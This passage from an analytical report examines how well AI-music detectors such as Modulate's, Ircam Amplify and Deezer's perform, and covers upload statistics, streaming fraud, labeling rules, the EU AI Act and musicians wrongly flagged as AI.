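Outsiders can't retrain a commercial API, so Liu and colleagues couldn't test Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI on generators they knew to be missing from the training. They also didn't run them on the pre-2010 music. But they did send both APIs 1,990 human tracks and 4,500 AI tracks, and the results varied enormously by generator:

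| | Ircam Amplify | Resemble AI |
| - | - | - |
| Suno tracks missed | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| MusicGen tracks missed | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| Udio tracks missed | 30.4% | 77.2% |
| Stable Audio Open tracks missed | 46.2% | 40.8% |
| Lyria tracks missed | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Riffusion tracks missed | 93.2% | 38.4% |
| Human tracks wrongly flagged | 9.0% | 70.8% |

Ircam Amplify caught every track from Suno but missed almost four-fifths of the tracks from Google's Lyria. Modulate has named only one generator from its own test, Suno 5.5, so buyers can't tell whether its API has similar gaps.

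Liu and colleagues suggest that the APIs did poorly because their training data differed from the test music. This is plausible, but neither company's training data is public, so the APIs could also have done poorly on music from generators they were trained on.

### Processing that hides AI music, and processing that incriminates humans

Processing can hide the traces of generation in an AI track, so that a detector misses it, or make a human track look generated. Pappas says that autotune and heavy compression don't fool Modulate's model. For musicians, the mistake that matters is having a human track flagged as AI, but most experiments measure only whether detectors miss processed AI tracks.

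For *The AI Music Arms Race*, Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) assembled 30,000 full tracks, 10,000 of them human recordings and 20,000 from users of Suno and Udio. They built several detectors on general-purpose audio features and compared them with an open-source detector and a commercial one, Ircam Amplify. A routine conversion of the audio fooled the commercial detector. According to Dugelay and colleagues, the other detectors in the study also failed under simple transformations.

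The human recordings in that study came from a collection published in 2011, so a detector might have partly learned to separate old music from new. Cros Vila and colleagues themselves argue that researchers in this field need to design experiments and define "AI music" more carefully.

Liu and colleagues also tested the detectors on AI tracks processed in common ways. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of unprocessed AI tracks, but 63.6% after MP3 compression, 54.3% after compression with OGG, another common format, and 41.9% after the volume was adjusted to a streaming service's standard level. Resemble AI missed 35.3% of unprocessed tracks and between 28% and 42% after these and other routine changes, so processing had little consistent effect on its already high miss rate. Each processed figure comes from about 300 tracks and could be off by several percentage points.

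The research detectors ConvNeXt, ViT and SpecTTTra missed 1% or less of the compressed tracks in all three formats tested. A vendor could therefore realistically claim at least resistance to file compression.

But Liu and colleagues processed only AI tracks. A detector that labeled every compressed file as AI would have scored perfectly.

Du and colleagues processed human tracks too. They set IncrementDET's thresholds on clean audio, where it wrongly flagged 3.5% of human tracks. After they converted the tracks to MP3, it flagged 33.9%. SpecTTTra's rate rose from 3.8% to 26.4%. Equalization, which boosts or cuts some frequencies, had almost no effect on either detector.

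Most of the loss in performance came from the thresholds, which the researchers had set using clean files. MP3 conversion raised the scores of human tracks, so many exceeded those thresholds. When the researchers set new thresholds using MP3 versions of human tracks, the false-positive rate fell back to around 5%, and IncrementDET still detected 93.2% of the AI tracks.

A Modulate customer could do something similar by using human-made songs, in the formats the customer receives, to choose thresholds for the API's scores. This wouldn't change the API's built-in verdict.

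### Edited human recordings as the comparison

A harder test is to separate AI music from human music that someone has altered. For *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026) collected 933 YouTube videos based on 95 songs. A third were AI versions, a third were edited versions such as remixes and slowed recordings, and a third were the originals. They kept all versions of a song in either the training set or a test set, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognizing the song.

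They then trained a spectrogram classifier on the AI and edited versions. On ten-second clips, it missed 16.4% of the AI clips and wrongly flagged 28.0% of the edited ones. The researchers had trained it on edited music and given that music extra weight, so a detector trained only on clean originals might well do worse.

The classifier labeled a whole video as AI if at least a third of its clips scored high enough. This raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, to 81.1%.

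The four published scores for whole videos are consistent with a test on 56 AI videos, of which the classifier missed six, and 48 edited ones, of which it wrongly flagged 13 (27%). These group sizes match those listed for the validation set, which the researchers used to choose their settings, not the final test set. The researchers may have switched the two sets in their table. If they didn't, the scores come from videos that had already influenced the design and are probably somewhat too high.

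A false-positive rate of 27% would be far too high for a streaming service, but it isn't an estimate of the rate for Modulate's API. The classifier was trained on only about 420 videos, and a company with far more data could probably do better. The labels are also uncertain, because Moroşanu and colleagues relied on video descriptions and their own judgment. Some "edited" videos could contain AI-assisted changes, in which case a few of the false positives would actually be correct detections.

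The study also can't show which edits cause the problem, because it used whatever people had uploaded. But the results suggest that clean human recordings make the test too easy. Modulate hasn't said what kind of human recordings it used to measure its 95% precision, and it admits that its software sometimes mislabels heavily processed tracks.

### Changes in speed and pitch

Dugelay and colleagues compared the original artefact method with their redesign for speed changes. These are the F1 scores on a balanced set of Suno v5 songs and human recordings:

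| Training and test audio | Original artefact method | Redesigned method |
| - | - | - |
| Trained and tested on unaltered tracks | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Trained on unaltered tracks, tested on speed-changed ones | 0.8% | 73.2% |
| Trained and tested on speed-changed tracks | 67.5% | 98.6% |

The original method failed almost completely on speed-changed tracks, and training it on such tracks only partly restored its performance. The new design did better even without that training. When trained on speed-changed tracks, it performed nearly as well on them as on unaltered audio.

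The redesigned method still did poorly on pitch-shifted songs. Its F1 on those from Suno v5 was only 27.9%, which implies that it caught about one in six. Yet a randomly chosen AI track would have scored higher than a randomly chosen human track about 96% of the time. As with MP3 compression in the IncrementDET experiment, the scores still mostly separated AI tracks from human ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

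The new method still has to learn each generator separately, so a company could have excellent evidence for one of Modulate's claims and no evidence for the other.

None of these experiments directly tests autotune, which corrects the singer's individual notes and leaves the accompaniment unchanged. Changing the pitch of an AI track can move its decoder peaks, but ordinary pitch correction has no obvious way to create such peaks in a human recording. A detector that looks for these artefacts should therefore rarely mistake autotuned singers for AI, unless the correction software contains a neural decoder. A classifier that learns its own cues, however, might treat unnaturally steady pitch as a sign of AI.

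The studies also don't test heavy studio compression, which evens out loud and quiet passages and is unrelated to the compression that makes an MP3 file smaller. So Modulate's claims about autotune and compressed mixes are largely untested for any detector covered here.

### A test that would settle both claims

To test the claim about new generators, independent testers would need music that Modulate can't have trained on. The simplest way to get it is to wait for a new release. Suno's v6 models would have been ideal in September, but Modulate may have trained on their output since then. Testers could prepare everything else in advance and run the API within days of the next major release. Ideally, they would include a generator with a new design.

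They could generate 1,000 songs with each new system and 1,000 with each of several older ones. If the API detected 900 songs from a new generator, its true recall on that generator would probably be between 88% and 92%. Recall only slightly lower than on the older generators would support the claim.

The testers would also need about 5,000 human songs to check that the API wasn't detecting new generators' music just by flagging all unfamiliar music. Some should be recent songs by artists who can document how they made them, and others should come from before generators existed and from traditions that Western collections tend to leave out. If the API flagged 1% of the songs, its true false-positive rate would likely be between about 0.7% and 1.3%. The testers should report results for each group separately, using the same verdict or threshold for human and AI music.

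The human and AI songs should also match in genre, length, loudness and file format. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, point out that if the human songs are mostly classical and the AI songs mostly rap and pop, a classifier may learn to detect classical music. Length can also affect the results. When Du and colleagues cut human tracks to ten seconds and padded them with silence to the expected length, a version of SpecTTTra labeled all of them as AI.

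The best way to test the claim about processing would be to use the original studio sessions of perhaps 1,000 human songs. An engineer could make several versions of each song: an unprocessed mix, one with autotune, one with heavy studio compression, a fully mastered version and an MP3. Because every version has the same performance, any change in the API's output must come from the processing.

Suppose the API flags 10 of the unprocessed mixes and 60 of the autotuned versions, including the same 10. Autotune would have caused 50 false positives, and Modulate's claim would fail, even though the API classified 94% of the autotuned songs correctly. If the count rose from 10 to just 12, the result would support the claim. The testers should also process AI songs in the same ways, because otherwise an API that labeled every autotuned voice human would pass.

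Heavily autotuned and compressed pop hits from before music generators existed would be a useful supplement.

The test would involve fewer than 20,000 tracks. At Modulate's list price, checking 20,000 three-minute songs would cost $70, so the main expenses would be the studio sessions and the engineer's time.

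## How streaming services and distributors use detection and declared labels

Deezer has run its own detector on incoming music since January 2025, and its figures are probably the fullest public record of detection results on real uploads. By mid-2026, more than half of the new tracks on peak days were AI-generated, but they received a very small share of streams.

### What Deezer has found

The detector's daily count rose ninefold in a year and a half:

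| Date | AI-generated tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other uploads per day |
| - | - | - | - |
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| August 2025 | nearly 30,000 | about 20% | 120,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June to October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | – |

The figures for January 2025 and April 2026 come from Deezer (2026), those for November from Deezer (2025), and those for January 2026 from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, gave the August figures to NPR for a story that Michigan Public also ran as *AI-generated music is here to stay*. In July, Deezer (2026) announced that AI-generated tracks made up more than half of all uploads for the first time. According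 to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the daily figure was still nearly 90,000 in October.

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Apart from August, when the figures were rougher, it stays between 90,000 and 97,000, so nearly all the growth in uploads has come from AI-generated tracks. This stability is also mildly reassuring about the detector. If it were missing many songs from a new generator, they would have raised the last column, unless people uploaded less of their own music at the same time.

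AI-generated tracks get 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, up from about 0.5% in November 2025. Deezer attributes the low share to its policy of keeping flagged tracks out of recommendations. The policy probably helps, but most of these tracks might get few listeners even without it. On Apple Music, fully AI-generated music makes up more than a third of monthly uploads but less than 0.5% of listening, according to *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026).

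### How fraudsters use generated tracks

The recording industry's campaign site Keep Music Sound describes the same scheme that Pappas does, in which fraudsters upload tracks and use bots to stream them for royalties.

Generators make it easy to spread fake plays across many songs. Suppose a fraudster's bots make 50,000 plays a day, worth about $200 at $0.004 per stream. If they all played one song by an unknown artist, the service would probably notice. If they spread the plays across 1,000 generated songs, each song would get only 50 a day, which wouldn't look unusual.

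Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. It excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments, whether or not the music is AI-generated. If it had paid the same amount for every stream, fraudsters would have received 8% of the royalty pool.

Most of that 8% was on tracks that Deezer's detector had not flagged. If AI-generated tracks got 3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, their fraudulent streams made up 2.55% of all streams, or about a third of the fraud. If they got 1% of streams, they accounted for about a tenth of the fraud, and if they got the 0.5% that Deezer reported in November 2025, about a twentieth. These estimates are rough because the figures don't all cover the same period.

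A stream of an AI-generated track on Deezer was roughly ten times as likely to be fraudulent as an average stream, so a service could use a detector's flags to decide where to look for bots first.

### How a detector's errors affect its counts

Deezer counts AI-generated tracks by counting what its detector flags. The count therefore includes some human-made tracks and leaves out the AI-generated ones that the detector misses. If the error rates are known, a simple formula corrects for both:

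**true number of AI tracks = (flagged tracks − f × all tracks) ÷ (r − f)**

Here *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. Deezer says its detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. In April it flagged 75,000 tracks a day out of about 170,000. The first row of this table uses Deezer's own rates, and the others show what the true number would be if the detector were worse:

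| Recall | False-positive rate | True number of AI tracks per day |
| - | - | - |
| 99.8% | 0.01% | 75,100 |
| 99.8% | 1% | 74,200 |
| 99.8% | 5% | 70,100 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 83,300 |
| 70% | 0.01% | 107,100 |

Deezer's broad finding holds despite all of these. Even if the false-positive rate were 5%, which would be disastrous for musicians, Deezer would still be receiving 70,000 AI-generated tracks a day.

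Missed tracks seem to be the larger uncertainty. Moussallam's team acknowledged in 2025 that the tool could detect songs only from certain generators, so people could get around it. Deezer now lists Suno, Udio and Riffusion among those it covers and says it has made "significant progress" on detecting music without examples from the generator that made it. It doesn't give a recall figure for such music, and most detectors in published experiments did badly on it.

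Deezer's totals are also hard to reconcile with its daily figures. It counted 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million from January 2025 to August 2026. The difference is 28.6 million in eight months, or about 118,000 a day, but Deezer has never reported more than about 90,000 a day. It may have rescanned its catalogue with a better detector and found older AI-generated tracks that it had missed. If so, part of the growth in the total comes from better detection, not new uploads.

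*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One wrong flag is enough to put a listener in this group, so even a small error rate can inflate the figure. If everyone had 1,000 tracks and the detector wrongly flagged one human track in 10,000, about 10% of the listeners with no AI music would appear to have some, and the true share would be around 52%. A wrongly flagged hit could inflate the figure more than this estimate suggests, because it would be in thousands of people's playlists.

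If the error rates of Deezer's detector hold elsewhere, a distributor with 5% AI-generated uploads could expect about 99.8% of the tracks it flags to be AI-generated. Deezer also advertises "99.8% accuracy", which appears to be the detector's recall. Deezer's releases don't describe the test behind any of these numbers, so they warrant some of the same caution as Modulate's.

### What Deezer does with flagged tracks

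Deezer excludes flagged tracks from its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. It has also shown listeners an AI label since June 2025. In October it promised to add a setting before the end of 2026 to remove AI-generated tracks, albums and related artists from search results.

Deezer applies its label to whole albums, which it says reduces errors. It also says the label means that "one or more tracks" on the album were detected as fully AI-generated. If one flagged track is enough, labeling by album would make wrong labels more common. A human-made album with 12 tracks could be wrongly labeled because of a false positive on any one of them, and on a mixed album of the same length, a single AI-generated track would cause 11 human-made ones to be labeled too. Deezer may require stronger evidence than its description suggests.

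In July, Deezer said it would also take down AI-generated tracks that are used for fraud or that nobody has streamed for at least six months. The second rule could lead Deezer to remove a little-known musician's song by mistake. If the detector wrongly flags the song, Deezer stops recommending it, which makes six months without a stream more likely.

TIDAL announced on 29 June that it would automatically tag wholly AI-generated music and pay no royalties for it, according to Mixmag's *Traxsource and TIDAL introduce new AI detection tools*. The service also bars AI-generated uploads from direct sales to fans. A false positive on Deezer reduces a musician's exposure and gives their track a misleading label, but on TIDAL it could cost them all their income from the track.

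### The market Modulate entered

Deezer has also competed with Modulate since January 2026, when it began licensing its detector to other streaming services, distributors and rights organisations. Deezer says it has successfully tested the detector with Sacem, the French society that collects royalties for songwriters. Billboard uses the detector to help identify AI-generated songs in its charts.

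Deezer (2026) released a free checker for listeners thirteen days before Modulate's launch. It scans playlists from 20 streaming services for AI-generated music and is available in 27 languages. It is similar to the consumer tools that Modulate suggested other firms could build on its API.

Vobile, a company that tracks copyrighted material online, launched its AI Song Detector on 1 December 2025 and had reached version 7 by 10 August 2026. The change log in Vobile's *AI Song Detector* (2026) gives an idea of how much maintenance such a product needs:

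| Version | Date | Main changes |
| - | - | - |
| 2 | 7 January | Names the likely generator; accuracy about 10% better in relative terms, by Vobile's internal evaluation |
| 3 | 28 January | Can name Mureka and Sonauto |
| 4 | 24 February | Fewer false positives in "challenging edge cases" |
| 5 | 16 April | Can name Google's Lyria; more accurate on ElevenLabs and Boomy |
| 6 | 22 May | Fewer false positives again |
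| 7 | 10 August | Supports a new model from Treblo, formerly Sonauto; fewer false positives; copes better with changes in speed and pitch |

Vobile updated the detector about every six weeks and worked on false positives in three of the six updates. This suggests that false positives are hard to eliminate, though we can't judge how good the detector is from the update log because Vobile doesn't publish its error rates. The log also gives buyers a reason to ask Modulate how often it updates its models and what happens to old thresholds after an update.

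Traxsource, a download store for electronic music, began labeling tracks "human-made" or "AI-assisted" on 1 July. It works with two detection companies, SH Labs and SoundPatrol. According to the distributor RouteNote (2026), Apple says it has developed its own detection technology.

Some distributors want to check music before it reaches a streaming service. *Cyanite und Paradise Worldwide wollen KI-Musik auf Vertriebsebene prüfen* (Schwenger, 2026) describes one such project, which the distributor Paradise Worldwide and the music-analysis company Cyanite announced in Berlin in September. The streaming service would receive a recommended label with each delivery where technically possible. Paradise's managing director, Ralph Böge, complained that many products promise precise results but don't always deliver them in a way customers can follow. He was promoting a competing product, but Modulate's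 unexplained 95% figure is a fair example of the problem.

### Is Modulate ahead of an "industry standard"?

The comparison table on Modulate's product page doesn't name any competitor, so nobody can properly check its claims about an "industry standard". Deezer's and Vobile's descriptions of their own products support some of them:

| Modulate on the "industry standard" | Deezer, Vobile and Traxsource |
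| - | - |
| One combined score per track | Fits Vobile, which returns one AI score per request, plus the likely generator |
| No support for hybrid tracks | Fits Deezer, which doesn't typically tag AI-assisted music; Traxsource does label it |
| Thresholds fixed or not offered | Doesn't fit Vobile, whose customers can apply a threshold to the score |
| Frequent false positives on altered recordings | Deezer claims fewer than one in 10,000 human tracks; Vobile gives no rate |
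| Some vendors require negotiation | Fits Vobile's tool for AI agents |

Modulate's best claim is that it scores vocals and instruments separately. Neither Deezer nor Vobile advertises this, and Vobile's change log lists no scores for parts of a song. Deezer's researchers have built experimental methods that produce both kinds of score, as the hybrid-track studies showed, but the company describes its current product as a detector of fully AI-generated music.

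The threshold claim is much weaker, because Modulate's customers, like Vobile's, have to apply their own thresholds to the scores. Modulate's customers do get more scores than Vobile's.

Modulate is probably right that its API is easier to try than some rivals, since a developer can sign up and start sending it files. In July, Vobile (2026) made its detector available through assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, so users can ask in plain language whether a song is AI-generated, but they still have to contact its music team to get started. Deezer's playlist checker doesn't require a sales call, but it's meant for listeners, not companies with unreleased files.

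The false positive rate is the most important row in Modulate's table. If Deezer's figure is even roughly right, at least one competitor already has very few false positives.

### What uploaders have to declare

Other services have relied mainly on declarations, despite the weakness Pappas points out. Apple Music introduced its Transparency Tags on 4 March 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*, the tags cover artwork, the track, the composition and the music video. Labels and distributors apply the tags. Apple argued that these companies "must take an active role in reporting" AI use, as Engadget's *Apple Music can now flag AI content* reports.

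In *Apple’s New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse*, Anthony (2026) points out that Apple's original rules described the tags as both required and optional, and that Apple would take a missing tag to mean no AI was used. A distributor that carelessly left AI music untagged would therefore send Apple the same information as a musician who used no AI.

On 20 August, Apple told its partners that tags were now mandatory wherever AI had created "a material portion" of the content. It said listeners would see a "Made With AI" label later in the year. Apple hasn't given a percentage for "material portion", but it says anything "primarily derived from a generative AI service" counts.

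Making the tags mandatory gives Apple a rule to enforce, but it would still need evidence of violations. Apple could compare the tags with the results of its own detector. A smaller service could do the same with an API like Modulate's, and ask the distributor about tracks whose tags don't match the results.

Spotify's AI Credits let artists say how they used AI, according to Fortune (2026). The credits use a disclosure format from DDEX, an organisation that sets standards for the data that accompanies music. Wieduwilt, in *BBC asks why Spotify still has no AI music filter*, describes the system as voluntary. Modulate's sales page is therefore misleading when it lists Spotify first among services that "require AI disclosure or restrict AI monetization".

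Record companies have meanwhile tried to settle what a label should mean. On 10 July the recording industry's global trade body, IFPI, its American counterpart, the RIAA, and six other groups proposed two voluntary labels. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) defines them as follows:

- **AI-Generated:** AI made all or the primary portion of the recording's creative elements. Smithsonian Magazine reports that this includes AI lead vocals and key instrumental performances.
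- **AI-Assisted:** humans substantially created the recording and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments, but AI made some expressive elements.

These definitions suit separate vocal and instrumental scores better than a single one, but they don't match Modulate's three verdicts:

| Recording | Industry label | Modulate's API |
| - | - | - |
| Unedited Suno song | AI-Generated | `ai-vocal-music`, with two high scores |
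| AI lead vocal, human band | AI-Generated | `ai-vocal-music` |
| Human lead vocal, AI band | AI-Generated | High instrumental score; verdict unclear |
| Human singer and band, AI choir | AI-Assisted | May miss the choir, a known gap |
| Human performance of an AI-written song | None | `not-ai-music` |

The right-hand column shows what the API should return if it works as Modulate describes. Even then, a service can't tell from a single instrumental score whether AI played a "primary" instrument, such as lead guitar, or only a tambourine. It would need the artist to explain how AI was used, and perhaps to provide the stems.

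The two labels also leave out lyrics and composition, which Apple's composition tag does cover.

### The distributors' agreement

On 14 September, IFPI launched the Streaming Integrity Initiative, an agreement that makes distributors responsible for stopping fraud before it reaches the streaming services. Fielding (2026), in *Music distributors agree to new anti-fraud measures*, covered the launch, and Houghton (2026), in *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*, lists what the participants agreed to do:

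1. Verify uploaders' identities and their rights to the music.
2. Check recordings before release for copyright infringement, misleading metadata and "AI-related risks".
3. Investigate suspicious rises in streams and act against repeat offenders.
4. Share information about offenders where the law allows it.
5. Audit and upgrade their anti-fraud technology regularly.

Only the second requires a product like Modulate's, and the published summary doesn't name a detector or set a maximum error rate. Identity checks may well do more against the fraud in the earlier example. Uploading 1,000 songs under invented names is much harder if the distributor asks for a passport, and the check works whether or not the songs are AI-generated.

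The initiative has 24 supporters, including Universal, Sony, Warner and CD Baby. But Houghton notes that DistroKid and Believe, the owner of TuneCore, were missing at the launch. He says 30% to 40% of new music uploaded worldwide goes through DistroKid. Some of the absent companies belong to an older group, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance. Universal sued DistroKid the week of the launch, accusing it of enabling mass uploads of unauthorized AI-generated content, among other things.

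Modulate gives CD Baby, DistroKid and TuneCore as examples of possible customers. Of these distributors, only CD Baby has committed to screening through IFPI, so a fraudster it turns away could try the other two.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Modulate also markets its API as a way to avoid regulatory problems. On its product page, the company says that the EU AI Act requires disclosure of AI-generated content "in covered contexts", and that its software can find uploads with undisclosed AI content before they create "compliance exposure". The page doesn't specify which contexts are covered or who has to disclose.

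Article 50 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop generators and put them on the market, to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable way so that software can detect it. It also requires deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system for more than personal purposes, to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the work is evidently artistic, deployers may disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil people's enjoyment of the work.

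Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks.

Article 50 doesn't seem to require a streaming service to find or label a Suno song that someone else made and the service only hosts, because the service neither provides Suno nor used it to make the song. A song that imitates a real singer's voice might count as a deepfake, but the duty to disclose it would fall first on whoever made it. Wieduwilt suggests that the rules could force Spotify to act in Europe. That could happen through commercial pressure or other laws, but Modulate's phrase "compliance exposure" suggests a more direct obligation than Article 50 appears to create.

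The marking rule might reduce demand for audio detectors. If Suno's files carry a mark that survives ordinary editing, a service can look for the mark instead of estimating from the sound whether the music is AI-generated. It would still need a detector for music from generators that ignore the rule and for files stripped of the mark.

### What listeners say they want

Much of the case for labels rests on a survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online between 6 and 10 October 2025, in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. It used quotas to match each country's population. Deezer labels AI music and now licenses a detector, so it had an interest in the results.

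In the blind test that 97% of respondents failed, they heard two AI-generated songs and one human-made song. If passing meant judging all three correctly, someone who tossed a coin for each song would have a 12.5% chance of passing, but only 3% of respondents passed. Perhaps the AI songs were unusually convincing, the human song sounded artificial, or Ipsos counted "don't know" as a failure. Deezer's release doesn't name the songs or give the results for each one.

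The test shows that people can be badly wrong about particular songs, but it doesn't show Deezer's usual claim to be true, that 97% of people can't hear any difference between AI and human music. The test used only three songs, and a different choice could have produced a very different figure.

In a 2025 survey, 80% of respondents agreed that services should clearly label fully AI-generated music, and 73% of streaming users wanted to know if a service was recommending it. Fewer streaming users (45%) would have liked to filter it out, and 66% would have listened at least once out of curiosity.

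Ipsos repeated the survey in the same eight countries in 2026. Of the respondents, 80% wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music, and 41% would filter out fully AI-generated music. The share who wanted fully AI-generated music kept out of the main charts rose to 60%, from 52% a year earlier.

Wendel also reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, and contrasts this with the 57% of new Deezer subscribers who had some. The first figure comes from survey respondents in eight countries and the second from people who had just switched to Deezer, so the comparison can't show how many of the 74% were wrong.

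The demand for labels on AI-assisted music is good for Modulate, since Deezer's detector mostly doesn't flag such music. But listeners object to some uses of AI more than others. In the 2026 survey, 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% thought it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master.

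## Human musicians flagged as AI

In late April 2026, the distributor TuneCore flagged new music by the American metal band Zao for using generative AI. The band was preparing *Pillars*, a four-song EP of covers due out on 26 June.

Zao responded publicly with a screenshot of its recording session and a list of flaws, writing, "If we were using AI it did its job poorly." Metal Anarchy's *Zao* (2026) reprints the statement. The band said it hadn't corrected the timing or muted the breaths, had left mistakes in the drums, and had used no click track or drum samples. One track showed a clipping warning, a sign that its level was too high.

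Zao had used TuneCore for more than a decade, but couldn't get a person there to explain the flag, and said it would probably have to release the music only on vinyl. The band later said that "after blowing them up, all of a sudden they 'fixed' it". VICE reported that it then announced a digital release. None of the coverage names the detector or gives TuneCore's reasons. The detector can't have been Modulate's public API, which launched two months later.

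A screenshot isn't conclusive, because someone could split a generated song into stems and load them into the same software. Raw takes, including discarded ones, would be harder to fake. Evon Mullings, who manages the Jamaica Music Society, advises producers to check for heavy Auto-Tune and drums locked perfectly to the beat, because detectors can mistake a lack of human imperfection for AI. Zao's account counts against this common explanation of false positives, because TuneCore flagged the band even though its drums were full of imperfections.

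### What a wrong flag can cost

Mullings was commenting on another TuneCore case, described in Jamaica Gleaner's *'AI false positive becoming more common in music'* (2026). TuneCore refused to distribute *So Many Roads*, an album by the dancehall veteran Papa Michigan, because of one song, "Who Can Be Against Me". In its letter, TuneCore cited "indicators suggesting the use of generative AI tools" trained on improperly licensed data. Papa Michigan posted footage of the studio and the musicians, and appealed for a human moderator to review the song. The Gleaner doesn't report the outcome. He removed the song and released the rest of the album on 14 August.

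凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), a Chinese article about musicians who have to prove they didn't use AI, reports that TuneCore's parent company, Believe, announced in April that it would use detection to block music made with unlicensed generators, even if AI contributed only part of a track. To enforce this rule, a distributor has to determine both whether AI was used and which generator made the music, and it can get either wrong.

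Holding a whole album because one song was flagged also multiplies the risk of a wrong flag affecting a human musician, and Deezer's album labels may have the same effect. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent mistakes, a 12-track album of human-made music would have an 11% chance of at least one wrong flag.

Other musicians have had songs removed after release. Wieduwilt's *Real artist's song flagged as AI* describes how Ditto Music, another distributor, pulled "I Need U" by the independent artist JKLN from Apple Music, iTunes, TikTok and other services, though Spotify kept it. JKLN says she wrote, produced, recorded and mixed the song herself.

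In September, a Chinese producer called 海鲜面 (Haixianmian) complained that QQ Music had labeled several songs as AI, including one from 2016. For some, the service asked for more proof even after receiving the stems. Haixianmian uses VOCALOID, software that sings the notes and lyrics a user enters. The voice is synthetic, but the 2016 song predates Suno. Buyers of vocal detectors, including Modulate's, have good reason to test them on this kind of music.

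These musicians at least knew that something had gone wrong. If a service only stops recommending a song, the artist may see fewer streams and never learn why.

### The test behind the November reports

On 4 November, Boisvert named SubmitHub, Let's Submit, TrackVerifier and ACRCloud as tools that had wrongly flagged human-made songs. The errors most affected electronic music, including darkwave, post-punk and songs from the 1980s. She credited Digital Music News and gave no error rates.

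Her information probably comes from one small test, because 凤凰网 describes a test with the same four tools. In June, the German musician André Grafert released 23 covers of songs by the Swedish electronic band Twice a Man, under the name Coloured Tears. He says he made them with conventional music software and no generative AI. A publicity company, International Artist Marketing, ran them through SubmitHub, which flagged all 23 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Spot checks with the other three tools gave similar results.

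These 23 mistakes are weaker evidence than mistakes on 23 different musicians' tracks would be, because one person made all the tracks, presumably with much the same equipment. Whatever caused one mistake could easily have caused the rest. The result also depends on Grafert's account being true.

The company then got much better evidence by testing Twice a Man's original recordings from 1982 to 1986. SubmitHub wrongly flagged seven of them when the company submitted YouTube links, but classified the same seven songs as human when they came from Spotify. The difference must therefore have come from the audio files. SubmitHub replied that low-quality YouTube audio can cause false positives, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that MP3 conversion sharply raised false positives.

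The article doesn't give the total number of originals tested, so the seven flags can't be turned into an error rate.

SubmitHub also pointed out that its percentage is a probability, not the share of a song that AI made. King (2026), in *Human Enough?*, warns that platforms can treat such estimates as verdicts, and gives the example of a "93% human" score. If that score is well calibrated, about 93 of every 100 tracks that receive it are human-made, but a platform that requires at least 95% would reject them all.

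### Why the cases can't be turned into an error rate

The cases show that detectors and distributors make mistakes, and that musicians can lose a song or a release date as a result. The cases don't show how often this happens. Mullings says false positives are "becoming increasingly common" but doesn't give a count.

If a distributor receives 60,000 human-made tracks a month, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 600 of them, and one with a 0.1% rate would wrongly flag 60. In either case, perhaps two or three of the flagged musicians would have enough followers to attract a reporter, so the news coverage would look the same even though one detector made ten times as many wrong flags.

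Some complaints may also be false, since people who did use AI have a reason to deny it. Houghton's *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Exposes Huge Disclosure Gap* (2026) reports that SubmitHub found AI in 38% of a million tracks, and that 31% of creators denied using it. If the 31% refers to flagged tracks, there were about 118,000 denials. A 1% false-positive rate would explain only about 6,000 of them. For all of them to be honest, SubmitHub would have had to flag about 16% of human tracks. Many of the denials were therefore probably untrue, but the untrue ones can't be identified from these totals.

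The cases also provide little evidence about whether formal appeals work. TuneCore cleared Zao after the band complained in public, and a musician without an audience can't count on the same result.

People also make false accusations, so getting rid of detectors wouldn't end them. In the same week as Zao's dispute, fans accused the metal band Void Awaken of using AI, apparently because its recordings sounded so polished, according to Heaven's Metal Magazine's *ZAO Flagged for Generative AI* (2026). The American musician Lee Neitzel asked 210 strangers for feedback on a new version of his 2010 song, and about 10% of the responses mentioned AI.

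### Choosing a threshold

To see what fewer wrong flags might cost, suppose the distributor in the example also receives 40,000 AI-generated tracks a month, and its detector performs as follows:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| - | - | - |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| Human tracks wrongly flagged | 600 | 60 |
| AI tracks missed | 2,000 | 8,000 |

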